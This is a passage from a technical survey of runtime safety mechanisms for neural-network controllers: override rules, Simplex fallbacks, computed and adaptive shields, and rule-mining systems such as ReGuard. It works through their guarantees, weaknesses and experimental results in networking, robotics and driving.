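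If the checker finds a deadlock, it returns the sequence of events that leads there as a counterexample. Here that is the sequence in the table, and its last step shows which two rules conflict. The engineer still has to decide which rule takes priority. If the input rule prevents harm and the variety rule only encourages exploration, the engineer could let the variety rule block y2 only on inputs where the input rule does not apply. A correction that covered only the repeated input (2,1) would fail the next check, because three inputs of (0,1) followed by one of (1,0) lead to the same deadlock. The network outputs y2 for the first three without a rule forcing it to, and then both rules apply to the fourth.

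A new rule can also create a deadlock with a previously safe rule. DeepRM's rule cannot cause a deadlock alone because it leaves "pass" available. Suppose a developer adapts the Custard rule to the scheduler, so that it blocks "pass" after ten identical rounds of "pass". When the queue has been empty for ten rounds, the old rule blocks all five slots, the new one blocks "pass", and the scheduler stops.

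The number of combined states to check can multiply with each added scenario. Katz's variety rule has eight states, so 20 rules of that size would have up to 8^20, or about 10^18, combinations, although many could never occur. Katz argues that scenarios are easier to check than less restricted programs because they interact in a simple way, but does not report how long it takes to check a large set of rules for a network. A set of rules can also be free of deadlocks and still leave only a bad action. To rule that out, engineers have to state which actions are bad in which situations and check those properties too.

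### Rules that depend on the network's choice

Blocking works well for a short list of actions, but not for a rule such as "halve the sending rate that the network chose". In *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules*, Ashrov and Katz needed such a rule to add a polite mode to Aurora, the neural controller for Internet sending rates. In this mode, Aurora gives way to other traffic, in some versions by gradually reducing the network's chosen rate. To halve a chosen rate of 8 megabits per second, a scenario would have to block every rate except 4. But scenarios declare their blocks before the mechanism selects an event, so the 8 is not yet available when the scenario must specify which rates to block. The same problem affects any override rule whose condition Q refers to the network's current output.

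They first worked around this with a proxy event. The network's scenario still issues an event with its rate, but the scenario that sets the actual rate no longer responds to that event. The override scenario waits for it, halves the rate and requests a new event with the result. This works, but developers have to rename events in existing scenarios, which defeats the purpose of adding rules without changing the old ones. The override scenario must also stay in place even when there is nothing to correct, because no rate gets through without it. Adding another rule requires more setup. When Ashrov and Katz added a scenario to bring the rate back up, they needed another proxy event and had to give one of the two priority.

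Their solution is a modifier scenario, which acts while the mechanism is selecting an event. It has states and transitions like any other scenario, but it has a function f in place of the sets R and B. This function takes the modifier's current state, the events other scenarios request and the events they block, and returns the event that will happen. It may return an event that no scenario requested, but by convention it may not return one that a scenario blocks. An override rule then becomes ⟨P, Q, f⟩, with a function in place of the fixed replacement action. For the polite mode, f(x) = x/2, so a chosen rate of 8 becomes 4.

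Modifiers bring back part of the problem that scenarios were meant to solve, because the result can depend on the order in which they are applied. Suppose one modifier halves the rate and another limits it to 3. If the halving comes first, a rate of 8 becomes 4 and then 3. If the limit comes first, 8 becomes 3 and then 1.5. Blocks avoid this problem because they combine the same way in any order. Ashrov and Katz assume a single modifier in their definition, and in their redesign of Aurora they merge the rules for lowering and restoring the rate into one scenario. This avoids the conflict, but a developer who wants to add a third adjustment has to edit that scenario. When they published, they had not yet built modifiers into the existing software packages.

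As rules become more powerful, they could in principle take over the whole task. Katz believes they would not make the network redundant, because rules often only forbid some options and still depend on the network to rank the rest. This argument is convincing for a rule like DeepRM's, which can leave several jobs to choose from. It is less convincing for the two-action network, where blocking either action determines the outcome, or for a modifier that computes a new value. Engineers could measure how much the network still contributes by counting how often the rules leave it more than one option.

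### A fallback controller

Each of these rules responds to a particular fault that someone has found or imagined. Engineers can also specify unacceptable outcomes before they know of any fault, then intervene whenever the system comes too close to one of those outcomes.

The Simplex architecture does this with a second controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a high-performance controller that may be complex and has no guarantee, a fallback controller that keeps the system safe, perhaps with lower performance, and a decision module that switches between them. Zheng and colleagues stress that the arrangement depends on the fallback not having to do the same job as the high-performance controller, because a controller that only has to stop a vehicle is much easier to verify than one that has to drive it.

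The decision module must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent an accident. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small rover that drives among fixed obstacles and has a fallback that brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Its maximum deceleration is 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.2 metres to stop from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second and 0.05 metres from half that speed. A state is recoverable if the distance to the nearest obstacle is at least the stopping distance plus a safety margin of 0.2 metres and a further 0.01 metres for the gaps between sensors. At top speed, the nearest obstacle must therefore be at least 0.41 metres away.

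Ten times a second, the decision module simulates the network's proposed action for one step. If the resulting state would be recoverable, the rover carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over. The proof of safety is that the rover starts in a recoverable state, either the network's action or the fallback keeps it in one at every step, and no recoverable state is a collision. The proof does not depend on how the network works, so it covers even unforeseen failures that would lead to a collision.

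In the original Simplex design, the fallback stays in control until a person switches the main controller back on. Phan and colleagues return control automatically, but only once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, so that the two controllers do not keep alternating. They also retrain the network while the fallback is in control. The network continues to propose actions, a simulator works out where each would have led, and unrecoverable ones receive a large penalty. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. In tests of the network alone from 1,000 starting points, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached its target in 865 before this retraining. Afterwards, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached its target in 970.

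They also found that a safety layer can prevent a network from learning to avoid unsafe actions. In a pendulum-balancing task, they trained some networks behind a filter that replaced every unrecoverable action with a safe one, and they used only the safe action as a training example. Without the filter, these networks proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs. Networks that were penalized for proposing unrecoverable actions proposed none. Retraining a controller with its override rules switched on is therefore risky, because the rules can hide the mistakes that the network should learn to avoid.

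A fallback protects only against the outcomes that its definition of safety rules out. Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The device cannot remove insulin from the body, so the most the fallback can do is turn off the pump. A state is recoverable if turning off the pump now would keep blood glucose from falling below the safe range. The guarantee does not cover glucose that rises too high, which would happen if the pump stayed off indefinitely. Returning control to the network is therefore medically necessary for this device, and it also improves performance.

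Two later designs address practical weaknesses of Simplex. A decision module that switches to the fallback too early wastes the network's abilities. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tests a switching rule that needs little computation on a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network. The fallback took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable. A fallback can also be hard to verify in advance, particularly if it is a neural network too. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replace that verification with checks during operation. They proved that their design prevents collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, although the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

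### Shields computed from a specification

A shield also enforces a boundary, but engineers do not have to design a fallback controller for it. They write down a safety property and a simplified model of the environment, and an algorithm computes which actions are safe in each state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. It can express simple limits, such as "the tank never holds less than one litre", and rules about sequences, such as "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".

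The algorithm treats safety as a game between the controller and the environment, which the controller wins if it never enters an unsafe state. Alshiekh and colleagues mention a car that approaches a cliff and has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. In a small invented version, the road consists of cells, and the car's speed is between 0 and 3 cells per step. At each step, the car can change its speed by at most one, and then it moves the number of cells given by its new speed. The state (d, v) means that the car has d cells of road ahead and speed v.

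The algorithm starts with every state in which the car is on the road and deletes those from which the car cannot avoid leaving the road at the next step, namely (0,2), (0,3) and (1,3). It then deletes any state whose every action leads off the road or to a deleted state. This removes (2,3), because even hard braking leads to (0,2). Another pass finds nothing more to delete, so the car can stay safe forever from any remaining state. Suppose the car is in state (3,2) and the network proposes to speed up. The car would move three cells and still be on the road, but in the deleted state (0,3), so the shield blocks the action. Keeping the same speed leads to (1,2), which is safe, so the shield allows it. If the environment can also act, for instance if another driver may brake, the algorithm keeps a state only if the car has a safe response to everything the environment might do.

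Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that can come before the network and give it a list of safe actions, much like Katz's blocks, or come after the network and replace its choice only if that choice is unsafe. Either way, the shield is designed for minimum interference, so it forbids an action only if the action could endanger safety. Simplex is stricter because its boundary depends on what one particular fallback can do. A rover whose fallback only brakes, for example, must switch to it in situations where steering would also have worked. A shield computed from the same model would allow any action after which some safe course remains.

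The drawback is the amount of computation required. Phan and colleagues point out that the method needs a finite number of states and actions, whereas their own method works directly with continuous speeds and positions. A model with six quantities, each divided into 100 levels, has 10^12 states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the current workflow. Engineers keep only the features that matter for the safety property, which can make the model much smaller, and choose the probability with which the shield must enforce the property.

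Shields of this kind enforce safety properties but not liveness. They could prevent Custard from exceeding a limit, but they could not ensure that it eventually tries a higher rate. They also cannot prevent a failure that violates no stated property. Pensieve repeatedly fetched video at the lowest resolution, which harmed nobody and broke no obvious limit, so an engineer writing safety properties in advance would probably not have included one against it. An override rule suits such a case better because someone can write it after seeing the fault.

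### When the model is wrong

Katz's scenarios need very little knowledge of the outside world. A rule that blocks empty slots works as long as the program correctly reports which slots are empty. Simplex and shields guarantee more, but only if they correctly predict what each action will lead to.

The rover can hit an obstacle if its brakes are weaker than the model assumes. Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only half the assumed deceleration. From top speed, the rover now needs 0.4 metres to stop. If the fallback takes over with an obstacle 0.41 metres ahead, the rover stops one centimetre short, with its whole safety margin used up. If the brakes achieve only a third of the assumed deceleration, the rover needs 0.6 metres and hits the obstacle at about 0.45 metres per second, more than half its top speed. The decision module gives no warning because it uses the same wrong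 deceleration, and no other controller can take over from the fallback. Phan and colleagues also assume that the controllers know the full state of the system, and they leave deviations between the model and the real system to future work. A shield has the same weakness. If the car on the road of cells can slide one cell further than planned, (1,2) is no longer a safe state, but the shield still allows the car to enter it.

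One remedy is to make the simplified model allow for everything the real environment might do, as Alshiekh and colleagues require. The model then need not be exact. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to uncertain probabilities. Its shields allow for a set of possible values, instead of a single estimate, for the chance that an action leads to each outcome. But the more possibilities a model includes, the more actions the shield has to forbid, so a rover that always allowed for wet floors would drive too cautiously on dry ones.

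A model can also become wrong because of what other controllers do. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) reviews this problem in telephone networks, where one controller may switch off equipment to save energy while another adds capacity to reduce delays. Each decision can be acceptable alone, but it assumes that certain resources are available, and the other controller may have just changed them. The paper proposes recording these assumptions with every approved decision and reviewing the decision when one of them no longer holds. So far this is an initial design without experimental results. The problem resembles the deadlock between two rules but is harder to check, because independent controllers may not share an execution mechanism that would expose the conflict.

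### Shields that measure their surroundings

Adaptive shields start with a pessimistic model and relax it as measurements come in. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a certain point. The driver, or a neural controller, commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants that depend on the train and the track. The shield stores a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If the strongest braking command is B, the train is certain to decelerate at a rate of at least

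(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ).

Suppose B is 1 metre per second squared and the bounds are initially 0.7 and 0.2. The guaranteed deceleration is 0.5, and a train travelling at 20 metres per second needs up to 20²/(2 × 0.5) = 400 metres to stop. If measurements later improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.1, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 0.8 and the distance falls to 250 metres, so the controller may start braking 150 metres later. An expert proves once, before the train runs, that the shield is safe for all values of the bounds, so the program only has to insert new numbers during the journey.

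The measurements contain random errors, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. Feng and colleagues give the shield a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the engineers will accept, for example one in a million. Each improved bound uses part of this budget, and once it runs out, the bounds can no longer change. Averaging more measurements gives a tighter bound for the same share of the budget. A separate learned policy chooses when to use the budget and which measurements to combine. It must choose without access to the measured values, because otherwise it could select measurements that happened to look favourable.

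They tested the method in four simulated tasks, including train control and collision avoidance between aircraft. In the aircraft task, a controller without a shield scored 6.7 on average after training, but it crashed 987 times during training and 25 times in later tests. It never crashed with either a fixed, pessimistic shield or an adaptive one, but it scored only 4.5 with the fixed shield, compared with 6.6 with the adaptive one. In one of the train tasks, the scores were 10.0 without a shield, 5.8 with a fixed one and 9.1 with an adaptive one. The adaptive shields recovered most of the score lost with the fixed shields, although each result is an average of only three training runs.

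The guarantee holds only in what Feng and colleagues call a compatible environment, where the equations describe the real system correctly and the measurement errors follow the assumed distribution. The unknown numbers in the equations may take any values that the specification allows. If the equations wrongly assume that the train responds linearly to commands, more measurements will not correct the mistake and may lead the shield to assign high confidence to a wrong bound.

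Even when the model has the right form, the values of θ and φ may change. The shield only ever tightens its bounds on them, which is sound as long as both are constant. If it computes the bounds on dry rails and rain then reduces the train's braking power, it keeps using the dry-weather bounds and may let the train accelerate when it should already be braking. Feng and colleagues handle one kind of change in another version of the shield, for tracks with an unknown slope. Its bound loosens as the train moves away from the last measurement, at a rate that depends on how quickly the slope can vary. Engineers could treat weather or worn brakes in a similar way, but they would first have to know how fast braking power can decline.

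## Experiments that add rules around an unchanged network

A direct way to test rules is to run the same network with and without them. Because the weights stay fixed, any difference in the results must come from the rules or from chance. Engineers wrote the rules by hand in some of the following experiments, while an algorithm derived them from recorded mistakes in others.

### A polite mode for Aurora

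Aurora is a neural network that chooses a sending rate for a short interval, receives statistics on how well the data was delivered, and then chooses the next rate. Its training rewarded it for using as much of the connection as possible. In *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules*, Ashrov and Katz added a polite mode, in which Aurora yields to other traffic, without changing any weights.

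They first ran the network inside a scenario-based program with no override rules and confirmed that it performed as well as the original. Then they added three scenarios. The first monitors the connection and signals when Aurora should yield and when it may recover. The second lowers the rate at once to a fixed low value, in steps, or exponentially. The third raises it again, immediately or gradually.

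Ashrov and Katz tested the mode, with its fixed low rate and gradual recovery, in Aurora's simulator. The actual rate matched the network's output until the first signal to yield, then dropped to the fixed value and later climbed again. It kept falling and recovering as conditions changed. In another run, Aurora shared a simulated connection with a hand-written program that also tries to send as much as it can. When Aurora lowered its rate, the other program's throughput rose. Ashrov and Katz only suspect that Aurora's lower rate caused the rise. A run with the same traffic and the rules switched off would have tested this.

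Rules can therefore add a function as well as remove a fault, at least when engineers can state exactly what the output should be. However, the reduced rate also determines the statistics that Aurora receives next. While the rules hold the rate down, those statistics may show little loss, leading the network to output higher and higher rates. Returning control to the network immediately could then cause a sudden jump in the rate, which the gradual recovery avoids.

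### A cautious Turtlebot

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning steers Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot, through a maze without a map. The network receives laser measurements of the distance to nearby obstacles, along with the target's direction and distance. It assigns a probability to each of three actions (forward, left and right), and the program picks one at random using those probabilities. If left has a probability of 50%, the robot turns left half the time.

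Ashrov and Katz wrote one rule that blocks "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, but their published results are for a different rule, which rejects any action whose probability is below a threshold and draws again. They wrote it after noticing that weaker networks often crashed after the program repeatedly drew low-probability actions. In the example above, a threshold of 25% would rule out "forward", and the robot would turn left with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and right with 37.5%. A threshold of 60% would reject all three actions, and the program would keep drawing forever. A threshold of up to one third always leaves at least one action, because three probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be below one third.

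To test the rule, the researchers trained a collection of networks with success rates from 4% to 96%. Each network tried to solve the same simulated maze from 100 random starting points, first without the rule and then with it. The rule greatly reduced collisions, and the networks generally reached the target more often. Their successful runs also took fewer steps on average.

Stronger networks gained less from the rule. Ashrov and Katz suggest that these networks assign high probabilities to their preferred actions, so the rule seldom applies. They think that networks with success rates between 16% and 70% had learned to head for the target but needed help avoiding obstacles. Part of the difference is probably that stronger networks have fewer failures to correct. A network that succeeds from 96 of 100 starting points has at most four collisions to prevent, while one that succeeds from 50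 may have dozens. Counting how often the rule applied would help separate the two explanations.

The drop in the average number of steps is somewhat stronger evidence than it first appears. The average covers only successful runs, and the additional successes under the rule presumably came from harder starting points, which would have raised the average. Ashrov and Katz attribute the drop to fewer wasted movements, but they do not compare their rule with the simplest alternative, in which the robot always takes the most probable action. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from removing randomness, and the threshold would be unnecessary.

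Chance also makes the result for any single network uncertain. If a network succeeds half the time, its success rates in two sets of 100 runs can easily differ by up to 14 percentage points even when no rule is added. The similar pattern across many networks is better evidence than any one comparison.

### Rescues that would have happened anyway

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured how much of an apparent improvement comes from chance. They studied π0.5, a neural network that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions, and chooses its movements partly at random. They left its weights unchanged and added a small second network, which took over for 40 steps when the simulated robot stalled and then returned control to π0.5.

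In one task, the robot had to hit a block with a hammer. Without correction, it succeeded in 54 of every 100 attempts. With correction, 63.5% of the 46 failures became successes (about 29 attempts), but 29.1% of the successes became failures (about 16), for a net gain of 13.5 percentage points. The researchers also reran the original network without correction from the same starting situations. In that rerun, 43.2% of the failures became successes and 36.8% of the successes became failures, about 20 attempts in each direction.

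About two thirds of the apparent rescues would therefore have happened anyway. A study that reported only the number of rescued failures would greatly exaggerate the rule's benefit. Ashrov and Katz avoid this bias by comparing total collisions and solved mazes, so lucky and unlucky runs should cancel out on average. But totals also vary a lot between tests. When Sheng and colleagues repeated the same 324 hammer attempts eleven times, the unchanged network's highest and lowest success rates differed by 14.5 points.

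The correction produced no detectable gain in the other three tasks. In the hammer task, a short hand-written script that moved the arm back to its position 120 steps earlier raised success by about 15 points, and the second network did no better. A planner with access to the full state of the simulation lowered success by about 15 points when it took over at every alarm, although the researchers did not save the paired results for that test.

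### Traffic rules around a driving network

Most experiments of this kind measure performance, but *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also counted collisions. It put five hand-written rules around TransFuser v6, a neural network that drives a car in the CARLA simulator. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering at high speed.

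The network's command consists of a steering value and an acceleration value between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle). Each rule calculates a limit on one of these values, and the program carries out the closest command that respects every limit. At a red light, for example, the highest speed from which the car can still stop is √(2ad), where a is its deceleration and d is the distance to the stop line. With a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and 12 metres to go, this speed is 12 metres per second. The rule subtracts the car's actual speed from this speed and divides by a constant to get the highest permitted acceleration value. For a car travelling at 14 metres per second and a constant of 4, that value is (12 − 14)/4 = −0.5, or half brake. Four of the rules set upper limits on acceleration, so the lowest limit applies whatever order the program evaluates them in.

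The test used 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair had the same hazard on the same road, but one used familiar objects and layouts and the other used unfamiliar ones. The car drove each route three times.

| | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Success on unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Unfamiliar routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
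| Unfamiliar routes with a collision with the surroundings | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Unfamiliar routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Unfamiliar routes on which the car drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

In 300 runs, these percentages correspond to a drop from 19 to 9 in runs with pedestrian collisions, and from 45 to 23 in runs with collisions with the surroundings. The second drop is less likely to be due to chance. The researchers took the scores without rules from a public leaderboard instead of running both versions side by side. Part of both drops could therefore come from variation between separate tests, which was large in the hammer task.

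The rules slowed driving and made some drives fail that would otherwise have succeeded. On another set of familiar situations, they reduced success from 99.0% to 94.8%. The rules would raise the overall success rate only if unfamiliar situations made up more than about 9% of driving, based on the figures in the table, or 28%, based on the other set. But this measure counts arriving too late and hitting a pedestrian equally as failures. Someone who considers a collision much worse than a delay would accept the rules even if unfamiliar situations were far rarer.

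The rules also work only if the car's sensors detect the hazard. In one test, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated, but radar detected a solid object, so the rules intervened. In another, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane. The rules could not supply a better path, so they stopped the car, and the simulator recorded a timeout. On a real road, a car stopped in front of oncoming traffic may still be in danger.

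### Rules mined from a network's internal activity

Engineers may know that a network makes mistakes without knowing which inputs cause them. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) looked for warning signs inside TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how many metres the aircraft is from the line and how many degrees it has turned away from it. A separate controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft.

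The researchers fed 5,554 images to the network and recorded the values of 160 neurons in its last hidden layers. They marked an output as wrong if it was off by more than one metre or five degrees. A decision-tree algorithm then searched for combinations of neuron values that had occurred only with wrong outputs. One of the rules has eight conditions, such as "neuron 85 in the first of these layers is at most −0.998". The network was wrong on all 755 images that matched this rule.

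When a rule holds, the system discards the image and takes another. After a fixed number of consecutive rejections, it switches to a safe state. The rules rejected 1,983 of 11,108 images, or 18%. The average error was lower on the remaining images than on the full set.

| | All images | Images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in position | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Average error in heading | 7.86° | 6.39° |
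| Position in the correct class (of five) | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Heading in the correct class (of three) | 69.99% | 76% |

The averages improved because the system ignored bad images, not because the rules corrected any estimate. The figures imply that the rejected images had average errors of about 1.7 metres and 15 degrees. The rejected images were therefore worse than average, but the network had still put about a third of the accepted images in the wrong position class. The rules also discarded 840 images whose heading the network had classified correctly.

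Păsăreanu and colleagues then built a mathematical model of the aircraft, the controller and the network's error rates. In this model, the rules made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. The model also gives a very low probability of switching to the safe state, because it treats each image as having an independent 17.9% chance of rejection. At that rate, ten consecutive rejections would occur about three times in 100 million. But consecutive images of the same stretch of taxiway in the same light are similar, so if the rules reject one, they will probably reject the next.

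Average error rates can also hide differences between conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the Boeing images into bright and dark and models the network's errors separately for each. Separate models are more informative when an aircraft taxis at dusk and receives one dark image after another.

Mined rules do little to make the network easier to understand. An engineer can read the condition on neuron 85 but cannot tell what kind of image satisfies it, and retraining the network could make the condition meaningless. Rules about a controller's inputs avoid both problems as long as the inputs keep their meaning.

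### Searching for avoidable failures

Hè and colleagues built ReGuard, a system that searches for failures in a neural controller and derives rules about the controller's inputs from them. They tested it on three finished controllers without changing their weights: Pensieve, which picks video resolutions; Sage, which sets Internet sending rates; and Park, which assigns incoming jobs to ten servers.

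ReGuard looks for conditions that produce high regret, which is the difference between the controller's performance and the best available alternative's under identical conditions:

R(e) = J(best alternative, e) − J(controller, e).

Here e is a sequence of conditions, such as the capacity of a connection from moment to moment, and J is the total reward. Suppose a controller scores 20 on a very poor connection, where the best alternative scores 22. On a good connection, it scores 60 and the best alternative scores 95. The controller's score is lower on the poor connection, but its regret there is only 2, compared with 35 on the good one. A search for low scores would mostly find broken connections, on which no controller could do well.

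For Sage, the alternatives are BBR, Cubic and NewReno, three established hand-written programs. For Park, they are three simple policies: choose the server that will finish the job soonest, the one with the shortest queue, or the fastest one. Pensieve's alternative is less realistic because it is given the connection's capacity for the next few pieces of video in advance. It tries every combination of the six quality levels, which for five pieces means 6^5, or 7,776, combinations. Part of Pensieve's regret therefore comes from lacking information about the future that no real controller would have.

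A second neural network conducts the search, choosing the conditions step by step. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with the regret as its reward. For Sage, it can vary capacity, packet loss and delay. Sage and the three alternatives each run in a separate copy of an emulated network, so one program's traffic cannot affect another's results. Conditions change in the same way and at the same time in every copy.

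Hè and colleagues prove that the regret they find is close to the highest possible if the search is nearly optimal and the alternatives are nearly as good as the best policy in the class they consider. They do not prove that their search is nearly optimal, so a worse failure may exist. Each failure they find is still real, because a known alternative did better under the same conditions.

### From failures to a new set of rules

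High regret shows a controller performed badly over a whole sequence, but not which decisions caused this. ReGuard compares the controller's decisions with those of the best alternative and gives each situation one of three labels. "Back off" means the controller acted too aggressively, for instance by sending data too fast. "Push harder" means it was too cautious. "Abstain" means the regret was small or the right correction was unclear, so the controller should keep its own choice.

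A learning algorithm then looks for simple conditions that predict the labels, defining "high" and "low" relative to normal traffic. One rule requires Sage to send more aggressively if packet loss is in the top 5% of normal values while delay is in the lowest quarter and the recent delivery rate is in the lowest tenth. These conditions describe a controller that has overreacted to a few lost packets. In one test, the connection's capacity suddenly fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second. Sage cut the number of packets it allowed in transit from 261 to 11 and took 9.15 seconds to return to half its earlier level, compared with 0.05 seconds for BBR.

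The correction depends on the type of action. Sage's rules raise or lower its output by a small fixed amount. Pensieve's rules limit the range of permitted resolutions, and the system picks the permitted resolution that the network scores highest. Scenarios block outputs in a very similar way in Katz's method.

ReGuard then repeats the search on the protected controller to find failures that the rules missed. It adds the new examples to the earlier ones and learns a new set of rules from scratch. Hè and colleagues prefer this to adding patches, which could contradict older rules and accumulate as special cases. Relearning can also correct an earlier threshold that was too strict or too loose.

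Katz adds rules one at a time, so an engineer can leave an approved rule in place. Relearning may change any rule in any round, so someone has to review the whole set again. An old failure also stays fixed only if the new rules still cover it. Hè and colleagues keep the old examples in the data to make this more likely, but they do not test relearning against patching.

### Results for Pensieve, Sage and Park

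The following figures are average gaps between each controller and the best alternative. Sage's gap is the share of achievable performance it lost, and Park's is a relative loss in job completion time, which can exceed 100%. Pensieve's gaps are on a logarithmic scale, where each additional point means a gap ten times as large.

| | Pensieve | Sage | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic, no rules | 1.09 | 1.66% | 0.29% |
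| Conditions found by the search, no rules | 4.84 | 63.84% | 43.49% |
| Share of the gap removed by the first set of rules | 85.0% | 80.0% | 79.1% |
| Repeated searches: before any rules | 4.84 | 63.84% | 33.45% |
| Repeated searches: after one round | 1.93 | 15.28% | 6.16% |
| Repeated searches: after two rounds | 1.22 | 3.82% | 3.21% |
| Repeated searches: after three rounds | 1.24 | 3.78% | 2.43% |

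Hè and colleagues report a starting gap for Park of 43.49% in their comparison of search methods and 33.45% in their experiment with three rounds. The 92.7% reduction they report after three rounds is relative to the 33.45% gap.

The repeated searches were a harder test than the first set of rules had, because each one targeted failures that the current rules still missed. The first set was tested on more conditions of the kind it came from. Even so, three rounds brought all three controllers fairly close to their performance on normal traffic, and the third round added little for Pensieve and Sage.

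Results were mixed on conditions found by other methods. The rules removed at least 90% of Sage's gap on two other sets of difficult conditions. But on conditions found by Indago, a tool that trains a separate network to predict failures, the rules removed only 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's.

Pensieve's figures also show a weakness in regret as a measure. In its largest single mismatch, Pensieve requested video at 4,300 kilobits per second over a connection that carried only 1 kilobit per second, so each second of video would have taken 4,300 seconds to download. The alternative chose the lowest quality, at which each second would still have taken 300 seconds. Neither version was watchable, but the regret was huge because the reward penalises every second of waiting. By contrast, an unnecessarily low resolution can lose at most about 4 points of picture quality for each piece of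 video. A search for the largest regret is therefore unlikely to find the low-resolution fault that Eliyahu and colleagues discovered.

Random testing found an average gap of 40.66% for Sage and 4.00 for Pensieve, larger than every other method except ReGuard found. It was much less useful for Park.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

The rules did not harm performance on normal traffic, where they reduced the gap by 18.7% for Pensieve, 33.4% for Sage and 36.1% for Park. Hè and colleagues also fine-tuned the controllers by continuing to train them on the difficult conditions, some on one kind and others on all kinds together. They also ran Genet, a training method that presents increasingly hard conditions, for 20 rounds, twice as many as in its original study. None of these methods protected the controllers from the worst conditions as well as the rules did. In the worst cases, retraining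 increased the gap on normal traffic by 24.3% for Pensieve, 81.1% for Park and about 15-fold for Sage.

These percentages differ greatly in importance. Park's normal gap was only 0.29%, so an 81.1% increase raised it to about 0.5%, which few operators would notice. If Sage's gap of 1.66% grew 15-fold, Sage would lose about a quarter of its achievable performance.

The comparison also gave the rules an advantage. ReGuard learned from the decisions of an alternative that had succeeded under the same conditions. Sage was fine-tuned on recordings of its own behaviour under the difficult conditions, and those recordings may contain few examples of the right response. A fairer test would train the network on the same labels as the rules. The rules did better than several common ways of retraining, but this doesn't prove that changing the weights must fail, and other retraining studies have used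 different methods.

The rules add some computation. Sage must make a decision every 10 milliseconds. Its average decision took about 41% of that time without rules and at most 50% with them. All three controllers stayed within their time limits.

### Small jobs on a slow server

Park's main mistake was sending jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. In one stretch of 107 decisions, a few bursts of large jobs arrived among many small ones. Park sent 97.3% of the smallest jobs to slow servers, including 86.5% to server 1. The policy that picks the server that will finish soonest sent 81.1% of them to fast servers. Across all the difficult workloads, at least one fast server was idle 98.0% of the time, yet Park sent 76.3% of jobs to server 1, compared with 5.6% in normal workloads.

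ReGuard deals with this in two steps. One rule marks a decision as risky if four conditions hold:

- The new job is small.
- Server 1 has noticeably more work than the least busy server.
- Server 9, a fast one, would still have little work after taking the job.
- The work is unevenly distributed across the servers.

"Small" and "little" mean that a value is in the lowest quarter of values for normal traffic, and the other two conditions require a value above that quarter. Other rules determine which servers Park may use. One permits server 9 if server 1 is relatively busy, server 9 is not, and both the average and total amount of work are low.

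Suppose a small job arrives while server 1 has a queue and server 9 is idle, and all these conditions hold. Park gives server 1 a score of 0.7 and server 9 a score of 0.1. If the rules permit only server 9, the job goes there. If they permit several servers, Park's scores determine which of them gets the job. If Park had already chosen server 9, the rules would not have changed the result.

Because the rules are readable, an engineer can check how they fit together. Another published rule permits server 7, but only if the work is evenly distributed. The risk rule above requires uneven distribution, so the two can never apply together, and the server 7 rule is useful only with a different risk rule. The published formula also does not cover a risky decision for which no server is permitted, the same kind of deadlock that can occur with Katz's scenarios. Finally, the rules refer to servers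 by number, so if an operator replaced server 9 with a slow machine, the rules would keep sending jobs there until someone changed them.

### Conditions that the search cannot vary

ReGuard's search covers only the conditions its designers included. For Pensieve, it varies only the connection's capacity. For Park, it varies the size and timing of jobs, but not the speed of the servers, and no server breaks down. For Sage, Hè and colleagues leave fairness between competing senders to future work. This omission could matter because many of Sage's rules make it send more aggressively after packet loss. On a shared connection, loss can be a sign that other senders need capacity, and a rule that improves Sage's score might do so by taking capacity from them.

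The Sage setup is more realistic than the others because it runs the actual Linux networking software over an emulated connection. The Aurora, Turtlebot and driving experiments used simulators, and the TaxiNet study used recorded images and a mathematical model. None of them put the rules into a machine that could hurt someone. Their closest measure of injury is simulated collisions, which depend on how accurately the simulator represents brakes, sensors and other road users.

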